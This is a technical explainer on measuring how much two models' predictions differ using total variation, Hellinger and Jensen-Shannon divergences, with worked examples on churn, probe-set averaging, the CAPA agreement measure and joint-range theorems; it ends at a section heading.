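A TV of 0.02 on an input can't flip a prediction with a margin above 0.04. Flipping a prediction that the first model made with a margin of 0.5 or more requires a TV of at least 0.25 on that input. If the mean TV across a probe set is 0.02, such flips can occur on at most 0.02/0.25 = 8% of the probes.

A large TV doesn't imply that the predicted labels differ. The two spam filters have a TV of 0.39 on every message and never disagree on a label. A small mean TV doesn't rule out many flips either, because every input could be a near-tie. The number of flips depends on how many inputs are close to a tie, which has to be measured.

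Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. Each copy and its original read the same text and predicted every next token. The share of positions where their most likely tokens differed was close to the mean TV, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. The theoretical bound allows several times as many differences.

A simplified case shows how a ratio near 1 can arise. Suppose a model's "yes" probabilities on a set of yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compression raises each of them by 0.02. The mean TV is about 0.02. The predictions that were between 0.48 and 0.50 flip, and these are also 2% of the questions. Those between 0.50 and 0.52 were equally close to a tie, but they don't flip because compression moves them away from it.

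In speculative decoding, the acceptance rate equals 1 − TV when the large model samples its tokens. When it always takes its most likely token, it accepts a drafted token only if the two models' hard predictions agree, and the acceptance rate has no exact formula in terms of TV. Felicio still predicted the measured acceptance rates from mean TV with an average relative error of 1.1 to 2.4%.

In a later test on three new models, however, the ratio fell below 1 on computer code for two of them. Rounding also creates flips that have little to do with the models. Felicio's models stored their outputs in a 16-bit format so coarse that the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of positions, and at up to 6.2% for some combinations of model and text. With the mildest compression, these ties caused most of the flips.

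### Surrogate churn

The disagreement rate, or churn, has long raised the question of how much of it comes from near-ties. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, designed a softer version to find out. *Surrogate churn* divides each model's probabilities by that model's highest probability, raises the results to a power α, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences:

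½ Σ |(p/max p)^α − (q/max q)^α|

Surrogate churn divides each probability by the largest one in the same prediction, raises the ratios to a power α, and averages half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models over the inputs. The power α acts like an inverse temperature. For the predictions (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), surrogate churn is 0.04 with α = 1, 0.33 with α = 10 and 0.98 with α = 100. As α grows, every ratio below 1 shrinks to 0 and only the top answer's ratio stays at 1, so surrogate churn approaches ordinary churn.

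Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each run was about 92% accurate, but pairs of runs disagreed on 8.0% of the test images on average. Surrogate churn with α = 1 was 9.2%. They concluded that the argmax alone did not explain the disagreement, because the probabilities also differed substantially. But the two figures don't show how many of the disagreements were near-ties, because surrogate churn also counts images where the labels agree and only the confidence differs.

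Surrogate churn isn't on the same scale as TV. It divides each model's probabilities by that model's highest probability, which magnifies differences between unconfident predictions and can make the result exceed 1. If one model is certain of a class and another gives that class and nine others 0.1 each, TV is 0.9 but surrogate churn with α = 1 is 4.5.

### Agreement and TV can rank methods differently

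*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports agreement and mean TV side by side for eight comparisons on two datasets. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights, each weighted by how probable it is given the training data, instead of using one trained set. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a realistic network, so the paper approximates it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws sets of weights in a long simulation. For CIFAR-10, the simulation took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. This is far too much for practical use, but the result is good enough to serve as a reference for methods that need less computation.

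Each method's predictive distributions were compared with those of HMC on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the same images. Agreement is the share of images for which the method and HMC predict the same class.

| Method | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Mean TV, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-10-C | Mean TV, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC run against two others | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
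| SGHMC-CLR | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGHMC-CLR-Prec | 91.0% | 0.111 | 79.7% | 0.205 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

SGLD and the three SGHMC methods add random noise to training and collect weights along the way. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. Mean-field variational inference fits a normal distribution to each weight.

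Agreement and mean TV both rank SGHMC-CLR best and the same two methods worst, but they order some of the methods in between differently. On the ordinary images, the deep ensemble agrees with HMC more often than SGHMC-CLR-Prec does, yet its mean TV is higher. On the corrupted images, the ensemble has higher agreement than SGLD and SGHMC but also a higher mean TV. According to the paper's text, the ensemble has a lower TV than SGLD and SGHMC on CIFAR-10, but the paper's table gives 0.115 for the ensemble, 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC.

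The likely reason is that deep ensembles are more confident than HMC, as Izmailov and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. If an ensemble picks the same label as HMC but gives it a higher probability, the extra probability increases TV without reducing agreement. Some of these reversals are small compared with the variation between runs. On the corrupted images, the ensemble's lead over SGHMC in agreement is 0.3 percentage points, and each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.2 over three runs. The gap in TV, 0.220 against 0.203, is several times its standard deviation.

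Felicio's near-equality between label flips and TV holds only loosely here. The disagreement rate is 0.74 to 0.83 times the mean TV on the ordinary images and 0.84 to 1.05 times on the corrupted ones. If both models' outputs on the relevant inputs are available, counting the changed labels directly is more accurate than estimating their number from TV.

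## How should values be averaged over a probe set?

Comparing two models on 1,000 inputs gives 1,000 values of TV, H² or JS. The usual summary is their average, the *mean divergence*. This mean equals the divergence between a single pair of larger distributions, which explains most of its useful properties.

### The mean as one divergence

Suppose we pick an input x from the probe set with probability w(x), which is 1/n if all n inputs count equally, and let a model answer it. Model 1 produces the pair (x, a) with probability w(x)p(a|x), where p(a|x) is its probability for answer a on that input. Model 2 produces the pair with probability w(x)q(a|x). The ratio of the two is p(a|x)/q(a|x), because w(x) cancels. The *f*-divergence between the two distributions over pairs is therefore

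Σ w(x) q(a|x) f(p(a|x)/q(a|x)), over all inputs x and answers a

For each input x, the terms add up to w(x) times the divergence on x, so the total is the weighted mean divergence. Polyanskiy and Wu call it the conditional *f*-divergence.

Because the mean is an *f*-divergence, mean TV, H² and JS stay between 0 and 1, and no channel can increase them. The channel receives the input along with the reply, so it can be a grader with an answer key, which may mark the same reply right on one question and wrong on another. So if mean TV is 0.03, the models' accuracies on sampled answers differ by at most three percentage points.

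In the guessing game, the mean applies to a player who sees one randomly chosen question and its answer. This player's best success rate is (1 + mean TV)/2, and mean JS is the average number of bits the answer gives about which model produced it. A player who sees the answers to all the questions has far more evidence, so the mean doesn't apply to them.

Both models must receive the same inputs, and each input must have the same weight for both. Logs from two services with different users don't meet this condition, since the questions and answers would differ even if the models were identical.

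### Pooling the answers before comparing

Averaging each model's predictions over the whole probe set before comparing them can hide any amount of disagreement. Suppose one model answers A to the first of two questions and B to the second, and another model does the reverse, all with certainty. TV is 1 on each question, so mean TV is 1. But averaged over the two questions, each model gives A and B probability 1/2 each, so the TV between the averages is 0.

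The same thing can happen with refusals. If one model refuses only medical questions, another refuses only legal ones, and each topic makes up 10% of the prompts, both models refuse 10% of the prompts. The pooled TV on the refusal label is then 0, while the mean TV is 0.20.

Pooling each model's answer distributions over the probe set never gives a larger *f*-divergence than averaging the divergences for each x. This property is called joint convexity. It holds because pooling drops x from the pair (x, a), which merges all pairs with the same answer, and merging can't increase an *f*-divergence.

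A pooled value is therefore a lower bound on the mean. If one model refuses 3% of prompts and its replacement refuses 8% of the same prompts, mean TV is at least 0.05, and we can conclude this even without per-prompt data.

On yes-or-no questions, comparing pooled TV with mean TV also shows whether the change has a consistent direction. The two values are equal if one model gives "yes" at least as much probability as the other on every question. If mean TV is 0.10 and pooled TV is close to 0, the second model gives "yes" more probability on some questions and less on others, and the shifts nearly cancel.

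The pooling result holds for TV, H² and JS, but not for the average of the Hellinger distance H, because H isn't convex. Suppose model A never refuses either of two prompts, while model B refuses the first 10% of the time and never refuses the second. H is 0.227 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so the mean is 0.113. After pooling, the refusal rates are 0% and 5%, and H is 0.159. The Jensen-Shannon distance has almost the same mean and pooled value. Pooling lowers H² slightly, from a mean of 0.0257 to 0.0253.

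### Averaging before or after taking the root

An engineer who wants a distance can average the Hellinger distance H over the probes, or average H² and then take the square root.

Suppose H² is 0.01 on 99 probes and 1 on the last, where the models never give the same answer. H is 0.1 on each of the 99 probes and 1 on the last, so

mean of H = (99 × 0.1 + 1)/100 = 0.109

root of mean H² = √((99 × 0.01 + 1)/100) = √0.0199 = 0.141

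The root of the mean is never smaller than the mean of the roots, and they are equal only if H is the same on every probe. The one extreme probe contributes 9% of the mean of H but 50% of the mean of H². The choice can change which of two comparisons looks closer:

| H² on 100 probes | Mean of H | Root of mean H² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on 99 probes, 1 on the last | 0.109 | 0.141 |
| 0.0144 on every probe | 0.120 | 0.120 |

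The mean of H and the root of mean H² both obey the triangle inequality. The mean does because H obeys it on every probe, and the root of mean H² does because it is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over pairs (x, a). The same applies to JS and its root. TV involves no root, so there is no choice between two averages.

The root of the mean of H² is the better default, because the mean of H² is an *f*-divergence and pooling can't increase it. The mean of H makes sense if a few extreme probes shouldn't dominate the result. A report should state which one it uses.

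SciPy's `jensenshannon` function returns the distance for each probe, which is the square root of the divergence, so it is easy to average the roots by accident. Squaring that average doesn't give the mean divergence. In the Hellinger example, mean H is 0.109, which squares to 0.012, while mean H² is 0.020. Squaring each value before averaging gives mean JS.

### What the probe set leaves out

A mean divergence compares the models only on the probe set. If it is zero, the two models gave identical predictions there, but they could still differ on every other input. For example, two spam filters might match on 1,000 English messages and give opposite labels to every message in Portuguese.

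Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that models tend to differ more on inputs unlike their training data. They recommend diverse inputs if the result is meant to generalise. They also point out that the same score can mean different things on different tasks. For instance, a disagreement rate of 0.05 is low on a hard problem with many classes but high on an easy yes-or-no task where both models should be nearly perfect.

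If the probes are a random sample of real traffic, we can use them to bound the mean TV over all traffic. Suppose TV is exactly 0 on 1,000 random messages. A sample of this size contains no messages from a given 0.3% of traffic only about 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the models differ on at most 0.3% of messages, and mean TV over all traffic is at most 0.003. This bound is much tighter than the general Hoeffding margin of 0.043, but it doesn't cover traffic unlike the sample, such as a new group of users or a new type of request.

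If each input is at most c times as common in real use as in the probe set, the mean divergence in real use is at most c times the probe-set mean, because divergences are never negative. For example, suppose mean TV is 0.02 on a probe set in which 10% of the questions are about coding. If 30% of questions in real use are about coding, and questions within each topic are similar to those in the probe set, mean TV in real use is at most 0.06. The bound does not apply when real use includes inputs that the probe set lacks, because c would be infinite.

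### What to report beside the mean

A mean TV of 0.02 could come from a TV of 0.02 on every probe, or from a TV of 1 on 2% of the probes and 0 on the rest. A slight shift everywhere may not matter to any user, but a complete change on 2% of inputs probably would. The standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.14 in the second, and the 99th percentile is 0.02 in the first and 1 in the second.

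The probes with the largest values are also worth reading, since they often share a feature such as language, topic or format. The largest value itself is less useful than a percentile for comparing probe sets, because the maximum tends to rise as more probes are added and a percentile doesn't.

Per-group means show whether the differences are concentrated in one kind of input. If mean TV is 0.01 on 900 English prompts and 0.21 on 100 Swahili prompts, the overall mean is 0.03, which describes neither group well. The overall mean is the average of the group means, weighted by group size.

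However, small groups give less certain results. For a random sample of only 100 probes, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence grows to 0.136. Looking at more groups also raises the chance that at least one has a large mean by luck. Covering 20 groups of 100 probes simultaneously with 95% confidence requires a margin of 0.183. Choosing the groups before seeing the results avoids searching for the most dramatic split.

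### Accurate models look alike

The main objection to mean divergences is that two accurate models can look similar just because both are usually right. For example, two models might answer four-option questions with complete certainty, make mistakes independently and choose among the wrong options at random. If both are 90% accurate, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3 ≈ 81.3% of questions. If both are 50% accurate, they agree on only 33.3%. Because the models are always certain, TV, H² and JS are each 0 or 1 on every question, so all three means equal the disagreement rate. That rate is 0.19 for the accurate pair and 0.67 for the other, even though the mistakes are independent in both pairs.

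Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to JS in particular in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They ask whether one language model can reliably check or teach another. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks won't catch them, so they need to know how much the two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance.

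*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) applies the same idea to one model's answers in different languages. If a model is 95% accurate in both English and Spanish, high agreement between its answers is unsurprising. If it is 50% accurate in two languages with little training data and still makes similar mistakes in both, the agreement is more informative.

A mean divergence doesn't always need correcting for accuracy. If a company is replacing one model with another and wants to know how much its users' answers will change, a mean TV of 0.02 is a correct measure, whether the models are similar because they are accurate or for some other reason. The correction matters when the question is about shared mistakes, or when comparing pairs of models with different accuracies.

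Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes more similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

### CAPA, step by step

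Their measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), builds on error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Error consistency is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, corrected for the share expected by chance. It ignores confidence and counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and CAPA addresses both problems.

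The paper illustrates the calculation with two questions, each with two options. The first option is correct on question 1 and the second on question 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | first |
| Question 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | second |

The observed agreement is the probability that the models give the same answer if each samples independently. On question 1 it is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and on question 2 it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The average is 0.61.

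Each model's average probability for the correct option is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 for model 1 and (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 for model 2.

The chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with these averages. They are both right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and both wrong with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. CAPA assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so it divides the probability that both are wrong by the number of wrong options, which is 1 here. The chance agreement is therefore 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505.

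CAPA is the observed excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

CAPA = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.21

An error consistency of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would. Positive values indicate more similar mistakes, and negative values less similar ones. The value is 1 in this example because both models are right on question 1 and wrong on question 2.

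CAPA depends heavily on which answers are correct. If the first option were correct on both questions, the average probabilities for the correct option would be 0.85 and 0.65, chance agreement would rise to 0.605, and CAPA would fall to 0.01. Mean TV would still be 0.20 and mean JS 0.041 bits, because the models' predictions would be the same. CAPA would fall because the models would now agree on right answers, and their accuracies already explain that agreement.

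### Why JS is hard to correct

Goel and colleagues considered applying the same correction to JS, replacing the observed agreement with 1 − JS and the chance agreement with 1 minus the JS between the two unrelated models. They rejected this because the result has no intuitive meaning, whereas CAPA's observed agreement is the rate at which sampled answers match. They call an accuracy correction that keeps JS's information-theoretic properties an "interesting open problem".

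The substitution can also make the formula undefined, as in the two-question example. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the unrelated versions both predict (0.55, 0.45). The JS between them is 0, so the chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The same happens for any two models with equal averages.

The chance level of JS depends on more than each model's average probability on the correct option. A model with an average of 0.55 could give the correct option 0.55 every time, or it could be certain every time and right on 55% of questions. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models of the first kind have a mean JS of 0, while two of the second kind have an expected mean JS of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495 bits. CAPA avoids this problem because its observed agreement multiplies the two models' probabilities, and the average of a product of unrelated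 quantities is the product of their averages.

One possible baseline for JS is its average after shuffling the questions. On yes-or-no questions, we can pair model 1's probability for the correct option on each question with model 2's on every question in turn. In the example, the four pairings have an average JS of 0.122 bits, about three times the 0.041 for the true pairs. But with more than two options, a wrong option on one question has no natural match on another. Dividing the mean JS by this baseline can also violate the data-processing inequality, because merging answers can lower the baseline by a larger factor than the mean, which raises the ratio.

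A cruder approach is to report mean JS separately for questions that both models get right, that only one gets right, and that both get wrong. The mean within each group is still an *f*-divergence. But the groups depend on the pair of models, so group means for different pairs may be taken over quite different questions.

### What CAPA gives up

CAPA needs a correct answer for every question, so it can't be used for most open-ended requests, where no single answer is correct. Mean TV, H² and JS can be computed on any prompt for which both models' probabilities are available.

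Identical models can have a CAPA below 1, because two samples from the same uncertain distribution often differ. In the example, model 2 and an exact copy of itself have an observed agreement of 0.55 and a CAPA of 0.09. Model 2 and model 1 have a CAPA of 0.21, so by this measure model 2 is more similar to model 1 than to itself. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every yes-or-no question, its CAPA with its own copy is exactly 0. TV, H² and JS measure difference, and they are 0 for identical models however uncertain the models are.

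Goel and colleagues defend this behaviour, arguing that two models should count as agreeing more if both predict (0.999, 0.001) than if both predict (0.8, 0.2). CAPA can also use hard predictions, which give each model's chosen option a probability of 1. Copies of an imperfect model then get a CAPA of 1, but the measure ignores confidence.

Wrong answers are often spread unevenly, because many questions have one especially tempting wrong option. Suppose that two models are 50% accurate on four-option questions and make mistakes independently, but when both are wrong, they choose the same option 60% of the time instead of 33%. The models agree on 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 40% of questions, compared with the 33.3% expected under CAPA's assumption of an even spread, so CAPA is 0.10 even though their mistakes are independent.

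In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured this effect in 38 language models and found that two models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were spread evenly. Their alternative measures how often both models give the same wrong answer, counting only cases in which at least one is wrong. The chance level comes from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. In the example with a tempting option, the observed and chance rates are both 0.25 × 0.6/0.75 = 0.20, so the corrected value is 0.

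CAPA is higher than this measure for the same pair of models, but the two rank pairs in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 1.00 on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The choice therefore matters more for deciding whether a pair shares mistakes beyond chance than for ranking pairs. This measure needs answers from many other models, while CAPA needs only the two being compared. Tieman and Markou describe CAPA as undefined for questions with numeric answers, but Goel and colleagues suggest a version for these in which chance agreement is the product of the two accuracies, so any shared wrong answer counts as more than chance.

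Neither correction removes the effect of difficulty. Suppose two models know the answers to the same half of a set of four-option questions and guess independently on the rest. Each is 62.5% accurate, and they agree on 62.5% of the questions. The agreement expected by chance under CAPA is 43.75%, so their CAPA score is 0.33. All of the agreement beyond chance arises because the same questions are hard for both models. This is still a problem when choosing a model to check another's work, because the checker would be guessing on the questions where it is needed.

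## How do the three differ in what they are sensitive to?

Suppose an update changes a language model in two ways. The model used to answer "yes" and "no" equally often to a certain question, and now says "yes" 60% of the time. It also used to comply every time with a certain request, and now refuses 5% of the time. The measures disagree about which change is larger:

| Change | TV | H² | JS (bits) |
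|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.40) | 0.10 | 0.0051 | 0.0073 |
| (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.0253 | 0.0255 |

The shift towards "yes" is twice as large as the shift towards refusing when measured by TV, but the refusal shift is five times as large as the "yes" shift by H² and 3.5 times as large by JS. In the guessing game, the TV ranking matches the player's accuracy after seeing one answer, which is 55% on the yes-or-no question and 52.5% on the request. The H² and JS ranking matches how quickly the player can reach 99% accuracy, which takes about 530 answers to the question but only 77 to the request.

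TV depends only on how much probability moved. H² and JS also depend on where it moved, and they give more weight to a shift if the answer was rare. In this table, "yes" gains exactly one percentage point each time:

| Probability of "yes" | TV | H² | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 |
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00013 | 0.00019 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00087 | 0.0012 |
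| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

H² grows by a factor of 100 from the top row to the bottom, and JS by a factor of 70. Taking square roots narrows the gap but keeps the order. The Hellinger distance is 0.071 for the shift towards "yes" in the opening example and 0.159 for the shift towards refusing.

### Small changes

Write u for the relative change in an answer's probability, so that q = p(1 + u). When "yes" goes from 0.50 to 0.60, u is 0.2, and for "no" it is −0.2. As long as p gives every answer some probability, TV is exactly

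TV = ½ Σ p|u|

which is half the average size of the relative change, over answers drawn from p.

For Hellinger, √(pq) = p√(1 + u), and for small u the square root is close to 1 + u/2 − u²/8. The terms in u/2 cancel when we add up the answers, because p and q both sum to 1. That leaves Σ√(pq) ≈ 1 − ⅛Σpu², so

H² ≈ ⅛ Σ pu² = ⅛ Σ (p − q)²/p

For Jensen-Shannon, the midpoint is m = p(1 + u/2). Expanding the logarithms in KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m) in the same way gives ⅛Σpu² for each, so their average, JS in nats, has the same limit as H². In bits, the factor is 0.18 instead of 0.125. For the shift from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.40), Σpu² is 0.04, so the approximation gives 0.005. The actual values of H² and JS in nats both round to 0.00506.

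TV therefore averages the size of the relative changes, while H² and JS average their squares. Halving a small change halves TV and quarters the other two:

| Change | TV | H² | JS (nats) | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.40) | 0.100 | 0.00506 | 0.00506 | 0.00730 |
| (0.50, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.45) | 0.050 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00181 |
| (0.50, 0.50) to (0.525, 0.475) | 0.025 | 0.00031 | 0.00031 | 0.00045 |

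When two models are very similar, KL in nats is approximately ½Σ(p − q)²/p in either direction, about four times H² or JS. KL, H² and JS are therefore nearly proportional in this case and carry the same information.

Polyanskiy and Wu prove a general version for *f*-divergences with a smooth f. If we move a small fraction λ of the way from a distribution p to another distribution q, the divergence between the new distribution and p is close to λ² × f″(1)/2 × χ², where χ² is the sum of (p − q)²/p over the answers. The second derivative f″(1) is ¼ for H² and for JS in nats, and 1 for KL. The result doesn't apply to TV, because its f has a corner at x = 1 and no second derivative there.

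The squared rule fails when a model starts giving an answer that it never gave before. The formula then divides by zero, and Polyanskiy and Wu show that the divergence shrinks more slowly than λ². A new answer with probability ε adds about ε/2 to H², so H² is 0.0126 when refusals rise from 0 to 2.5%, about half its value when they rise from 0 to 5%. The formula is also inaccurate when a change is large relative to the answer's original probability. For a rise from 0.01 to 0.02, it gives 0.00126, while the actual H² is 0.00087.

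Dividing by the midpoint m instead of p avoids most of this problem. The sum ⅛Σ(p − q)²/m is 0.00085 for that rise and is always finite. Taneja proves in *Refinement Inequalities Among Symmetric Divergence Measures* that this sum never exceeds JS in nats. H² is at most twice the sum, even when the two models share no answers.

The expansion also applies to small changes in a language model's logits, the scores it turns into token probabilities. Adding a small amount δ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by about 1 + δ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. So u is roughly δ minus the average δ, and the average of u² is roughly the variance of δ. Suppose that compression adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every logit, and that the model spreads its probability over many tokens. TV is then about 0.040 and H² about 0.00125. Halving the noise reduces TV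 to about 0.020 and H² to about 0.0003.

### Why Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon rarely disagree

H² and JS agree in the limit of small changes, and they stay close for large ones. To see this, write t for |p − q|/(p + q), which is |2r − 1| in the guessing game. Each measure is an average over the same answers, drawn from m, of a score that depends only on t. *On Relations Between Tight Bounds for Symmetric f-Divergences and Binary Divergences* gives these scores in closed form, and we can expand them as power series:

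H²: 1 − √(1 − t²) = t²/2 + t⁴/8 + t⁶/16 + 5t⁸/128 + …

JS (nats): ½[(1 + t) ln(1 + t) + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)] = t²/2 + t⁴/12 + t⁶/30 + t⁸/56 + …

Every coefficient in the H² series is at least as large as the one below it, so the JS score never exceeds the H² score. The ratios of the coefficients are 1, 1.5, 1.875, 2.19 and so on, and they keep rising. Higher powers matter more as t grows, so the JS score falls steadily as a share of the H² score, from 1 when t is close to 0 to ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when t = 1. This holds for each answer separately, so it also holds for the averages:

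0.693 H² ≤ JS (nats) ≤ H²

In bits, this becomes H² ≤ JS ≤ 1.443 H².

Ordinary differences stay near the top of this range. If one model makes an answer twice as likely as the other does, the answer's JS score in nats is 0.99 of its H² score. The fraction is 0.91 when the answer is 10 times as likely and 0.80 when it is 100 times as likely. It falls to 0.693 only for answers that one of the models never gives.

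H² and JS can therefore rank two changes differently only if their H² values are within a factor of 1.443 of each other. For example, a rise in refusals from 0 to 1.2% has an H² of 0.0060 and a JS of 0.0060 bits. A shift from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.40) has a lower H², 0.0051, but a higher JS, 0.0073 bits. Such cases are uncommon, so sensitivity is usually not a reason to choose one over the other.

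Taneja proves that JS in nats is at most H² in another way, by comparing the second derivatives of the two functions f. The ratio of JS's second derivative to H²'s is 2√x/(x + 1), which is never more than 1. But the ratio falls to 0 as x approaches 0 or infinity, so this method gives no lower limit on JS in terms of H². Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Bounds Among f-Divergences*, compare the functions f directly, a method they call functional domination. For H² and JS, this amounts to comparing the scores above, so it also gives the factor of 0.693 in the lower limit.

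### How far TV can differ from the other two

As an earlier bound showed, neither H² nor JS can exceed TV. TV also sets a lower limit on both. It is the average of t itself, and the H² score, 1 − √(1 − t²), is a convex function of t, so Jensen's inequality gives

1 − √(1 − TV²) ≤ H² ≤ TV

Rearranging the left side gives TV ≤ H√(2 − H²), the bound used earlier in the guessing game. The JS score is also convex, so the same step gives

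0.72 TV² ≤ 1 − h((1 + TV)/2) ≤ JS ≤ TV, with JS in bits

where h is the binary entropy. The factor 0.72 is 1/(2 ln 2). It also follows from Pinsker's inequality, which says that KL in nats is at least 2TV². The TV from either model to the midpoint is TV/2, so each of the two KL terms is at least TV²/2 nats, or 0.72 TV² bits. (Sason and Verdú credit this inequality to Csiszár and Kullback, and note that it does not appear in the work of Pinsker's that people usually cite.)

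| TV | Lowest H² | Lowest JS (bits) | 0.72 TV² | Highest H² or JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.189 | 0.180 | 0.5 |

H² can vary by a factor of 200 among pairs of models with a TV of 0.01, but by a factor of less than 4 among pairs with a TV of 0.5. Rankings by TV and by JS can therefore conflict most when the models are similar. A pair with a TV of 0.1 may have a JS of only 0.0072 bits, so another pair with any TV above 0.0072 could have a higher JS. A pair with a TV of 0.5 always has a JS of at least 0.189 bits.

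For a given TV, H² and JS are lowest for mirrored two-answer pairs, such as (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) proves this for JS. They are highest when the models agree exactly on some answers and each puts all its remaining probability on answers the other never gives, as with (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). The refusal example, with a TV of 0.05, has only about half the highest possible H², because the refusals are new but both versions still give the compliant answers.

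Knowing the average of t² as well as the average of t narrows the range. *On Relations Between Tight Bounds* proves that H² is at least 1 − √(1 − Δ), where Δ is the average of t². For the refusal example, Δ is 0.0256, so H² is at least 0.0129. The lower bound from TV alone is 0.00125, and the true value is 0.0253.

A minimum on the probabilities that the models give can lower the maximum JS for a given TV. *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) proves that JS in nats is at most TV² divided by the smallest probability that either model gives to any answer. If two classifiers give every label a probability of at least 0.05 and their TV is 0.01, JS is at most 0.002 nats, or 0.0029 bits, whereas the general bound JS ≤ TV gives 0.01 bits. The new bound is tighter only when TV is below about 0.69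 times the smallest probability, so it is of no use for language models, whose rarest tokens have almost no probability.

### The joint-range theorem

A general theorem describes the *joint range* of two *f*-divergences, which is the set of all pairs of values they can take together. If we plot TV on the horizontal axis and H² on the vertical axis, each pair of predictive distributions gives one point, and the joint range is the region these points fill. The edges of this region give the best possible inequalities between the two measures.

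Harremoës and Vajda (2010), in *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range*, prove that checking distributions over two answers is enough to find the region for any number of answers. The region, or joint range, is the convex hull of the points that two-answer distributions produce, meaning those points together with all the straight line segments between them.

One half of the proof shows that every point on such a line is possible. It starts with two pairs of distributions over separate sets of answers. Both models then use the first set with probability 1 − α and the second with probability α. Every *f*-divergence of the combined pair is the average of its values for the two original pairs, weighted by 1 − α and α, just as a mean divergence is an average over inputs. Varying α moves the point along the straight line between the two original points.

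The other half shows that nothing lies outside the hull. For symmetric measures, each answer adds a score that depends only on its t and equals the divergence between the two-answer distribution ((1 + t)/2, (1 − t)/2) and its reverse. The point (TV, H²) for any two models is therefore a weighted average of points that two-answer pairs produce, with the same weights for both measures. KL isn't symmetric, so Harremoës and Vajda use a more general way of splitting the distributions to reach the same conclusion.

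Because the hull is two-dimensional, each of its points lies on a line between two of the two-answer points, so distributions over four answers can produce the whole region. For TV and JS, three answers are enough, but two are not. At a TV of 0.5, two-answer distributions reach a JS of at most 0.31 bits and an H² of at most 0.29, while the three-answer distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have a JS of 0.5 bits and an H² of 0.5.

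The theorem makes it easy to find such inequalities by computer. We can compute both divergences for a fine grid of yes-or-no pairs, plot the results and draw the hull around them. For TV and KL, the region has a lower edge, slightly above the bound from Pinsker's inequality, but no upper edge, because KL can be infinite at any TV above 0. *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013) extends the result to m divergences at once and shows that distributions over m + 2 answers are enough. To find which values of JS are compatible with a given TV and H², we therefore need to check distributions over at most five answers.

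### Large vocabularies

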